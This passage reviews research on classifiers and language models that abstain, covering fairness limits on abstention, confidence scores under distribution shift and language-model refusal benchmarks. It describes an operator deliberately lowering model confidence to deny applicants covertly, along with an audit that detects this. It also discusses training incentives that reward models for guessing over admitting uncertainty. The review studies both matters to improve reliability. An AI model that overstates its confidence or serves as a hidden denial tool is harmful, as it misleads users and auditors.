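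They also calculate how much abstention demographic parity requires. Suppose the share of qualified applicants is 30 percentage points higher in one group, the classifier errs on 10% of each group, and acceptance rates may differ by up to 5 points. The classifier must then abstain on at least 5.6% of the more qualified group. With an error rate of 2%, the minimum rises to 21%, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors that could even out the acceptance rates.

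Their formula counts acceptances as a share of the whole group, including people who get no answer, so abstaining on a qualified applicant lowers the group's acceptance rate as much as a refusal would. Their method can also reverse predictions, and in one example it turns acceptances into refusals for 20% of a group. Achieving parity between groups can therefore harm individuals. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) gives a single method for adjusting trained classifiers to meet both limits on abstention and group-fairness requirements.

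### Reasons for the reviewer and very small groups

Abstention alone does not make decisions fair. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), methods that could abstain had lower error rates, but methods that always answered did best on five of six fairness measures.

A human reviewer may also repeat an unfair decision without knowing what was wrong with it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) therefore attaches a readable reason to some abstentions. Its system first searches for suspicious rules in the classifier's predictions. For instance, the classifier might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of others with the same degree. For a person covered by such a rule, the system compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group. If the prediction looks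 unfair, the system sends the case and the rule to a reviewer when the classifier is confident, but reverses the prediction without review when the classifier is unsure. Reversing predictions without review is hard to reconcile with the aim of human oversight.

Most of these methods check only a few broad groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds also penalise small subgroups, and proposes abstaining only if the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup. A very small subgroup will rarely provide that much evidence, so its members will usually get an answer, though not necessarily a correct one.

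The evidence from medicine is still thin and comes mainly from chest X-rays and the medical expenses example. Researchers have tested the methods with group-specific limits mostly on tables of personal data, such as census records.

### Abstaining in order to refuse service

All these methods assume that the operator wants accurate confidence scores. Stephan Rabanser's 2025 thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, considers a lender who deliberately lowers the model's confidence for certain applicants so that the system marks them as uncertain. These applicants face a long review or extra demands, and many give up. The lender records few refusals, and an accuracy audit finds nothing wrong because the underlying predictions stay correct. When Rabanser tested this on credit data, targeting about 2% of the people, overall accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8%.

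The proposed audit tests the model's calibration on a reference dataset and limits the error allowed in each confidence range. If the model is right far more often than its confidence implies, someone may have lowered the confidence scores. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof shows that the results come from the lender's actual model without revealing the model.

On the credit data, the average calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but it reached 0.11 in the affected range. Even 0.11 understates the manipulation, because the model classified 94% of the targeted people correctly, while the manipulation aimed for a confidence of only about 0.6. The range probably also contained people about whom the model was genuinely unsure, which would hide part of this gap. Checking suspected groups separately would make the audit more sensitive.

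The audit works only if the reference data include enough of the targeted people. It takes less than a second per person for the credit and census models, but up to 333 seconds per image for the larger networks. At that rate, 1,000 images would take almost four days. A model can be underconfident by accident, so Rabanser treats a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent.

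## Can a better confidence score repair abstention under shift?

Normalising the logits helps many networks rank their predictions by confidence, but it uses only the networks' final outputs. Other researchers have looked for signs of error in the features, the numbers a network computes from an input just before the logits. Many of their scores come from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs and are often poor at separating a network's ordinary mistakes from its correct predictions.

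### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

A tumour classifier should answer a blurred scan if it would get the label right, but any answer to a scan of a broken bone is wrong because neither "benign" nor "malignant" applies. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that a detector of unfamiliar inputs has to separate unknown classes from known ones, whereas an abstaining classifier has to separate its correct answers from both its mistakes on known classes and its answers on unknown ones.

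The two aims conflict over those mistakes. Giving them higher scores improves a detector, because their classes are familiar, but makes an abstaining classifier accept more of them. The energy score, a popular detector, has this problem. It is log Σ exp(z_k), the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so it is high whenever any logit is high. Suppose a network gives one photograph logits of 12 for "cat", 11.9 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The energy is 12.6, so the photograph looks familiar, but the softmax confidence is only 0.52 because the cat and dog logits are nearly equal. A photograph with logits of 6, 0 and 0 has a softmax confidence of 0.995 but an energy of only 6.0, so a classifier that used energy as its confidence score would accept the ambiguous photograph first.

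Xia and Bouganis measured the effect with a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Energy was slightly better than softmax confidence at separating images of unknown classes from correctly classified images (an average AUROC of 0.921 against 0.910 over nine image collections). But it was much worse at separating misclassified images of known classes from correctly classified ones (an AUROC of 0.821 against 0.904).

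The problem also occurs when the classes stay the same and only the images change. Such an image can be far from the training data and still get the right label. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 19 existing scores on corrupted and otherwise shifted ImageNet photographs. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, softmax confidence had an average error AUROC of 0.854. The distance to the nearest training examples scored 0.494, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average relative to their usual spread, scored 0.423. Both distances were worse than random (0.5). They did better on EfficientNet-B4 (0.684 and 0.776) but still scored below softmax confidence (0.832).

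### Adding a feature score to softmax confidence

Xia and Bouganis tried to keep the strengths of both kinds of score. Their method starts from softmax confidence p and uses a feature score s only when s is unusually low:

score = −(1 − p) · (1 + exp(−(s − a)/σ)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of s on familiar data, and a is three standard deviations below the average of s. For a typical input, the second factor is 1.05, so softmax confidence determines the order almost alone. If s is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4, and a prediction with a softmax confidence of 0.95 ranks equal to a typical one at 0.60. But because the method multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − p, it has little effect on extreme confidence. At p = 0.9999, the same unusual features lower the prediction only to the rank of a typical one at 0.9992.

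One of the two feature scores tested is the total size of the features. The other is based on the residual, the part of the features outside the main directions in which the training features vary. Adding the residual score to softmax confidence raised the average AUROC for unknown classes from 0.910 to 0.926 and barely lowered the error AUROC. About 85% of that gain came from two of the nine collections, random noise and close-ups of textures. For unknown classes similar to the known ones, the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.855.

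Shin and Kim tested the combined score on shifted images of known classes, which Xia and Bouganis had not done. With the residual, its error AUROC was lower than that of softmax confidence on ViT-B/16 (0.847 against 0.854) and almost the same on EfficientNet-B4. With the size of the features, it was worse than softmax confidence on both models. A score that detects random noise can therefore be of little use for finding mistakes on blurred photographs.

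### Margins and a single measure of risk

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, count every accepted wrong answer equally, whether the input is ordinary, shifted or from an unknown class. They compute coverage and selective risk over the whole mixture of inputs. Suppose a classifier receives 900 images of known classes, of which it mislabels 90, and 100 images of unknown classes. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject the 100 unknown-class images and leave an error rate of 10% on the rest, while a perfect confidence score would also reject the 90 mislabeled images.

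They propose two scores that need only a trained classifier. The confidence margin, which Cattelan and Silva also tested, is the highest logit minus the second highest. The geometric margin divides each logit by the length of the weight vector that produces it before taking the same difference. Temperature scaling can change how softmax confidence ranks examples, but it doesn't change the ranking by either margin.

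Liang and colleagues expect margins to work under moderate shift because a small change in an input usually pushes the input just across the nearest boundary between classes, where the margin is small. In an artificial example with four clusters of points, the geometric margin did best until the shift mixed the clusters thoroughly, after which it lost its advantage at high coverage.

The table shows AURC multiplied by 100, which is the average selective risk in percent. The ImageNet results are for EVA, a large vision transformer. The last two columns combine familiar test data with wildlife photographs from new places and product reviews by new people.

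| Confidence score | ImageNet | With corrupted images | With unknown classes | Wildlife | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 3.4 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Confidence margin | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Xia and Bouganis's combination | 3.4 | 5.8 | 13.7 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Energy | 6.9 | 11.1 | 18.1 | 34.4 | 14.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.6 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 20.1 |

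On ImageNet, the confidence margin lowered the average risk by about one percentage point, with or without shifted images. This suggests that it mainly corrected a weakness in EVA's softmax confidence already present on clean images. The weakness was worst among the most confident predictions. On the mixture of clean, corrupted and unknown-class images, the average risk over coverages up to 10% was 5.2% with softmax confidence and 0.3% with the margin. On the wildlife photographs and reviews, which are natural shifts, the margin made no clear difference.

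That ImageNet mixture barely tests unknown classes, because they made up only 1.7% of the images, while corrupted photographs made up 93%. When unknown classes made up about a quarter of the images, as in the table's third column, the nearest-neighbour score did best. The best score therefore depends on the proportion of images from unknown classes, which nobody knows in advance.

Liang and colleagues also compared training for rejection with thresholding a confidence score under shift, and found that training gave no consistent advantage over a simple margin. They trained SelectiveNet and ranked its predictions either by its own selection output or by scores computed from its classification output. On CIFAR-10, with and without corrupted images, the selection output did about as well as the confidence margin and better than softmax confidence. On ImageNet, it did worse than both.

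### Comparing an input with past successes and failures

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the inputs that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

p_c(x) / p_w(x).

Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest errors.

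This rule gives the same order as Chow's, because the odds that an answer is right equal the likelihood ratio times the classifier's overall odds of being right. Suppose an input is three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. At a hospital where the classifier is right 80% of the time, the odds that its answer on this input is right are 3 × 4 = 12, a probability of 0.92. At a hospital where it is right 60% of the time, they are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, a probability of 0.82. If the two densities are the same at both hospitals, the best order is the same too. But at d = 0.1, the classifier should answer only when this probability is at least 0.9, so it should answer at the first hospital and abstain at the second. The threshold on the likelihood ratio would therefore need to be reset when the classifier's overall accuracy changes, even if the ratio were known exactly.

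To estimate the ratio, Heng and Soh divide the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. One version of their score is the difference between an input's Mahalanobis distances to the class averages in each set. The other uses the average logarithm of the distance to the k nearest neighbours in each set, with k between 25 and 50. In both versions, an input scores high if it lies close to correctly classified examples and far from misclassified ones. They then add the confidence margin, weighted so that neither part dominates.

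The theory gives little reason to expect that adding the two scores will help. If both scores were optimal, they would rank all inputs in the same order, and their sum would preserve that order. Any improvement must come from imperfect scores that misrank different inputs.

Heng and Soh mixed the original ImageNet photographs with each set of shifted ones. They tested EVA and a version of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. The table shows normalised AURC, for which lower is better.

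| Confidence score | EVA, clean | EVA, with sketches | EVA, with corrupted images | CLIP, average of seven test sets | Reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.256 | 0.319 | 0.215 | 0.387 | 0.401 |
| Confidence margin | 0.161 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.200 | 0.410 |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio | 0.187 | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.412 |
| Ratio and margin | 0.159 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 0.394 |

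The combined score did best in every column, but the margin alone accounts for 83% to 98% of the improvement on images. The Mahalanobis version with the margin did slightly better on EVA, with 0.155 on clean images and 0.143 with corrupted ones. On the reviews, no version did much better than softmax confidence.

Heng and Soh argue that their formula covers distribution shift automatically, because p_c and p_w include shifted inputs. The true densities do, but the estimates are made from the training data. If a new scanner causes mistakes in a region where the network used to be right, the estimated ratio will still be high there.

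The method also needs many labelled examples. On clean ImageNet, CLIP's normalised AURC was 0.246 with the margin alone and 0.187 after adding the nearest-neighbour ratio from the full training set. With only 0.1% of the training images, about one per class, the combination scored 0.245, so the ratio barely improved the score. If the network is accurate, even the full training set may contain too few of its mistakes, as with ConfidNet.

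### How CANARY works

CANARY, which Shin and Kim introduced in 2026, uses only past successes. It leaves the classifier unchanged and works in five steps:

1. Collect the features of all the training images that the network classifies correctly. ViT-B/16 produces 768 numbers per image.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most and remove them. For ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
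3. For a new image, take the predicted class and measure the distance from the image's residual to the 100th nearest residual among the correctly classified training images of that class.
4. Turn the distance into a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie further away. Turn softmax confidence into a percentile s_m in the same way, so that a high value again means a safe prediction.
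5. Combine them as w·log s_m + (1 − w)·log s_r, choosing w on clean validation images.

Suppose image A has a softmax percentile of 0.6 and a distance percentile of 0.5. Image B has a softmax percentile of 0.8 but a distance percentile of 0.02, meaning that only 2% of the correctly classified images lie further from their class. With w = 0.7, the scores are −0.57 for A and −1.33 for B, so B is rejected first. With w = 0.95, they are −0.52 and −0.41, so A is rejected first, as it would be on softmax confidence alone. Shin and Kim used values of w from 0.70 to 0.95 for their five main networks.

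The argument for using the residual is that the main directions mostly separate the classes, and softmax confidence already uses that information. In one experiment with ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the distance's error AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points when Shin and Kim combined the distance with softmax confidence, but they kept the comparison by class because it held up better on natural shifts.

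Removing the main directions matters little, however. On Swin-B, another vision transformer, removing 512 directions instead of none changed the combined error AUROC by less than 0.001, while CANARY's total gain on that network was 0.008. The benefit therefore seems to come from comparing an image with correct examples of its predicted class, not from the residual itself. Removing the directions does make the stored examples smaller.

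### 382 of 385 conditions, and the size of the gains

Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 shifts each: the 75 corruptions in ImageNet-C; ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that mislead classifiers; and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions by excess AURC and in 379 by error AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002.

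This is good evidence that CANARY rarely does harm, but a count of wins does not show how much it helps. The conditions are also far from independent, since 375 of them use corrupted versions of the same photographs. The table shows averages over the 77 shifts, with the reduction in excess AURC in the last column.

| Network | Weight w | Error AUROC, softmax | Error AUROC, CANARY | Excess AURC removed |
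|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 1.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 7.3% |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 10.2% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 10.9% |

Even on EfficientNet-B4, where CANARY helped most, about 89% of the excess remained. AUGRC fell from 155.3 to 153.3 accepted errors per 1,000 inputs.

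The gains were larger on some natural shifts. On the renditions, EfficientNet-B4's error AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841, though ViT-B/16's rose only from 0.827 to 0.829. But fDBD, which detects unfamiliar inputs by their distance to the boundaries between classes, beat CANARY on the renditions for all five networks and reached 0.856 on ViT-B/16. Averaged over all 77 shifts, fDBD scored well below softmax confidence for every network whose results Shin and Kim highlight in the table. Detectors can therefore find errors under some shifts, but relying on a detector is risky when an engineer doesn't know which shift to expect.

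CANARY helps most when softmax confidence is worst at separating correct from incorrect predictions on clean images. Shin and Kim tested this on two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with an error AUROC of 0.878 on clean images gained 0.08 percentage points under shift, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.42. So an engineer can use clean data to predict whether the method is worth adding.

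The same pattern raises the question of whether a simpler correction would do as well. The 19 competing scores did not include the confidence margin or normalised logits, though such corrections gave large gains on another EfficientNet in earlier tests. Until someone compares CANARY with these corrections on the same networks, it is unclear how much of its benefit requires the features.

### Inputs that look typical of the wrong class

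CANARY cannot catch a mistake if the image's features look typical of the wrongly predicted class. The chest X-ray classifier that detects tubes instead of fluid could make such mistakes. A scan of a patient with fluid but no tube may have nearly the same features as a healthy patient's scan. Its distance to correctly classified healthy scans is then small, so both parts of the score make the wrong answer look reliable.

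Shin and Kim acknowledge this blind spot and suggest adding information from outside the features, such as the raw image. Heng and Soh's method could in principle do better, because similar past mistakes would lower the score. But the training data would need to contain enough of those mistakes, and the patients most at risk are often the rarest. Satellite encoders whose embeddings barely change under cloud probably pose a related problem, because distances between embeddings can't reveal a change that the embeddings don't capture.

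### How much of the problem remains

The largest improvements came from replacing a poor softmax score, and most of them appeared on clean images too. They are still worth having, especially since the confidence margin needs only the classifier's outputs and so works with a purchased classifier. CANARY and the likelihood-ratio scores also need features and labelled training examples, which a hospital may not be able to get from the manufacturer. For networks whose softmax confidence already ranks well, using features has added little so far.

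A better confidence ranking also leaves many errors above any practical threshold. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 52% of the mistakes on known classes, with or without the residual score. Adding the residual score reduced the share of unknown-class images accepted from 43% to 35%.

The main results for shifted images of known classes include no test of a threshold. Liang and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work. CANARY scores might fall as images move away from the training data, and a fixed threshold would then reject more of them, but Shin and Kim use the score only for ranking. A hospital with a new scanner would still have to reset its threshold using labelled scans.

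## Do language models abstain when they would be wrong?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no fixed list of classes and no single softmax confidence for the whole answer. It can also abstain in words, by writing "I don't know" or asking for a missing detail. Engineers can put a threshold on a confidence score, as with an image classifier, or let the model decide when to decline.

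Errors are harder to count in text because one answer can have many correct wordings. A marking program that accepts only some of them counts the others as errors, which overstates selective risk.

Some questions also have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Even a perfect model would be guessing if it gave a definite dose. Models also sometimes refuse, for safety or copyright reasons, to answer questions they could have answered correctly. These refusals aren't evidence of uncertainty, so a test of abstention has to distinguish them from "I don't know".

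### Four confidence signals

**Token probability** is the closest equivalent of softmax confidence. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the answer in that exact wording. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It is Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.15, the most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5, although the three add up to 0.95. Long answers also score low whatever their quality, since 20 tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter.

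**Agreement among samples** accounts for different wordings of the same answer. The engineer has the model answer the same question ten times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the share in the largest group as the confidence score. If eight of the ten answers mean Paris, the score is 0.8. The method takes ten times the computation, and a mistake the model makes every time gets a score of 1.

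**Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It can be used even when a model returns only text, but Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which it performed poorly.

**A trained correctness predictor** is a second, usually much smaller model that learns from answers marked right or wrong, similar to ConfidNet for image classifiers. It can use token probabilities, properties of the question or the language model's internal features.

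### Questions from unfamiliar sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) compared a trained predictor with a plain threshold. They trained BERT, an early language model that answers a question by selecting a stretch of a given passage, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Each test had 8,000 questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as trivia or news questions, that the system had never seen. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but between 18% and 48% of the others, depending on the dataset.

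The predictor was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) whose inputs were the five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. It was trained on held-out SQuAD questions and 2,000 questions from a third dataset, which represented unfamiliar questions that a developer could foresee. The table shows the highest coverage at which each method met the required accuracy, averaged over 20 pairings of datasets.

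| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy (%) | Coverage at 90% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Softmax confidence, BERT also trained on the third dataset | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Softmax confidence averaged over 30 dropout runs | 57.5 | 29.6 |
| Predictor with dropout information added | 60.0 | 35.0 |
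| Perfect ordering | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The plain threshold did badly because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves of the test. At a softmax confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other half. When all the questions came from one source, the predictor had almost no advantage over the threshold.

Much of the trained predictor's advantage on mixed questions came from passage length, which differs between the datasets. Without that input, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%, so less than half of the gain over softmax confidence remained. The predictor had probably learned in part to recognise which dataset a question came from. Averaging over dropout runs did slightly better without a trained predictor, but took 30 times the computation.

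Some answers counted as errors were not real mistakes. For one pairing, Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 answers marked wrong that the predictor had rated as likely correct, and 62% were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the expected stretch of text.

They also tested whether the same scores could identify questions that the passage doesn't answer. With the best threshold, the predictor reached 54.0% accuracy and softmax confidence 53.1%, against 48.9% for a trivial baseline. Identifying such questions is therefore a different task from predicting the model's own mistakes, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

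### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

AbstentionBench covers the first of these skills. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. A question may do so because its answer is unknown, outdated or a matter of opinion, because it rests on a false premise, or because the context or the user's intention is unclear. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in ordinary problems. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

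Models abstained on anywhere from nearly all of the unanswerable questions in one dataset to almost none in another, which contained medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, were worse at abstaining than the models they started from. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with their original versions and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate. Giving one model more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. In their written reasoning, the models often expressed doubt or invented missing facts, then gave a definite answer.

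Telling the models when not to answer made them abstain more often without causing many needless abstentions. Their default behavior therefore seems to explain part of the failure, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that an instruction can enable a model to reason about uncertainty.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later work suggests the effect is not inevitable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tested an intervention that made reasoning models abstain more often on unanswerable questions and use 30% to 50% fewer tokens on them. Accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. Larger reasoning models also tended to be better at abstaining, unlike the Llama models in AbstentionBench.

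### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning training rewards definite answers too strongly. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a wild guess scores at least as well as abstaining. For a classifier, this corresponds to a rejection cost d of 1.

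If a wrong answer loses L points, Chow's rule applies with d = 1/(1 + L), as in UtilityBench when declining carries no penalty. For example, d is 0.5 when the penalty is 1 point and 0.1 when it is 9 points. Without a penalty, a model that maximises its score should never abstain, however well it can estimate its own chance of error.

One experiment supports this explanation. Tülu 3 is available in versions from successive stages of training, and abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. This is only one family of models, and other features of that stage could be responsible.

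The same incentive affects developers who want to do well on public tests. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that evaluates AI models, gave this as a reason for creating AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, so d is 0.5 and a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. This threshold suits a quiz better than questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can cause harm.

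### What AA-Omniscience measures

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates in October 2026 of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate in November of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Claude and GPT figures are for the setting at which the models reason longest.

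Training can quickly change how often a language model answers instead of abstaining when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Selective risk, unlike the hallucination rate, is the fraction of a model's answers that are wrong. It therefore depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly as well as on how often it abstains. The table shows two hypothetical models that each receive 100 questions.

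| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, often guesses | 70 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 20% | 52 |
| Knows little, cautious | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 29% | 12 |

The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate, but the answers it gives are more likely to be wrong. Hallucination rate and selective risk rank models in the same order when the models answer the same share of questions correctly. If two models each answered half of the questions correctly, hallucination rates of 4% and 59% would mean selective risks of 4% and 37%.

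These measures can differ widely for the same model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gave Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43. If every response was right, wrong or an abstention, about 24% were wrong and 9% were abstentions, which gives a hallucination rate of about 73% but a selective risk of only about 26%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, though a model that always abstains would have a rate of 0%.

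Abstaining on a question that the model would have answered correctly also lowers the rate, so a low rate can reflect needless caution. The model can also be wrong without guessing. If its training data repeat a false claim, every confidence signal may be high, and then no threshold would catch the mistake.

### Video questions with fewer frames

A confidence score also needs to fall when the model has less evidence. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first saw up to 18 frames from each video and then only 6, and stated its confidence each time. The system abstained when the stated confidence was below a threshold.

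| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all answers (%) | 23.6 | 27.4 |
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 (%) | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| Errors among accepted answers (%) | 9.4 | 9.3 |

With two thirds of the frames removed, the error rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points and average confidence fell by 2.8. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that the model does not detect when its evidence is insufficient, but confidence should track the chance of being right, not the number of frames. At the threshold of 0.71, the system abstained more often and its selective risk stayed the same, which is what a reject option should achieve under shift.

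Even the paper's main example of overconfidence fits this reading. With 6 frames, the model answered a question about two dogs incorrectly with a confidence of 0.70, so the threshold of 0.71 would have rejected the answer.

Token probabilities support Ortiz's conclusion better. Using a separate prompt that allowed only a one-letter answer, he also tested the model on frames from just the first half of each video. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of the chosen letter fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled, from about 5 to 9 percentage points. The fall in accuracy represents about 15 more errors on 300 questions, so the result suggests a problem but doesn't measure it precisely.

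Stated confidence also gave only coarse control over coverage, because the model used only a few round numbers. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 hardly changed coverage, while raising it to 0.92 cut coverage from 63.0% to 17.3%. A clinic that wanted the model to answer 40% of its cases could not do so with this score alone.

### Stopping before the answer

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it reaches a wrong answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let the model abstain partway through. After each token, a small network estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, and the model abstains if this estimate falls below a fixed value r. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, so the rejection cost is d = 1 − r. At r = 0.2, the model abstains once its estimated chance of being right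 falls below 20%.

To train the small network, they had the language model solve many problems and marked each final answer. They gave every partial solution the same label as the finished solution it came from. The network learned to predict this label from the language model's internal features, while the language model stayed unchanged.

They tested the method on two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Phi-3 solved 16% of competition problems when it answered all of them. At 10% coverage, 64% of its answers were right with the new method, compared with 34% for the best method that judged the question before the model began its solution. For Qwen, which solved 43% of the problems when it answered all of them, the figures were 91% and 69%. Judging the solution once, after its first 100 tokens, gave 33% for Phi-3 and 75% for Qwen.

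Neither asking the models whether they could solve a problem nor fine-tuning them to produce an "abstain" token helped much. A separate predictor on an unchanged model did better than training the model to abstain. The comparison did not include a threshold on token probability or agreement among samples, so it is unclear whether the predictor would also beat those simpler scores.

Davidov and colleagues prove that with exact probabilities, their rule never gives a lower average reward than always answering. But it can stop too soon. Suppose a solution has a 15% chance of success and r is 0.2, so the rule stops, for a reward of 0.2. If the next few lines had a one in four chance of revealing an approach with a 60% chance of success, and would otherwise reveal a dead end, waiting would give an average reward of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. The reward doesn't account for computation, so generating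 those extra lines doesn't reduce it.

The argument for stopping early is therefore that it saves computation. On average, the system stopped in the first half of a solution. Its token savings were 63% to 86% of those achieved by a method that rejects problems before starting at 90% coverage, and 92% to 95% at 10% coverage. Davidov and colleagues' main comparison does not include a method that judges the finished solution, so it does not show how much accuracy the system loses by stopping early.
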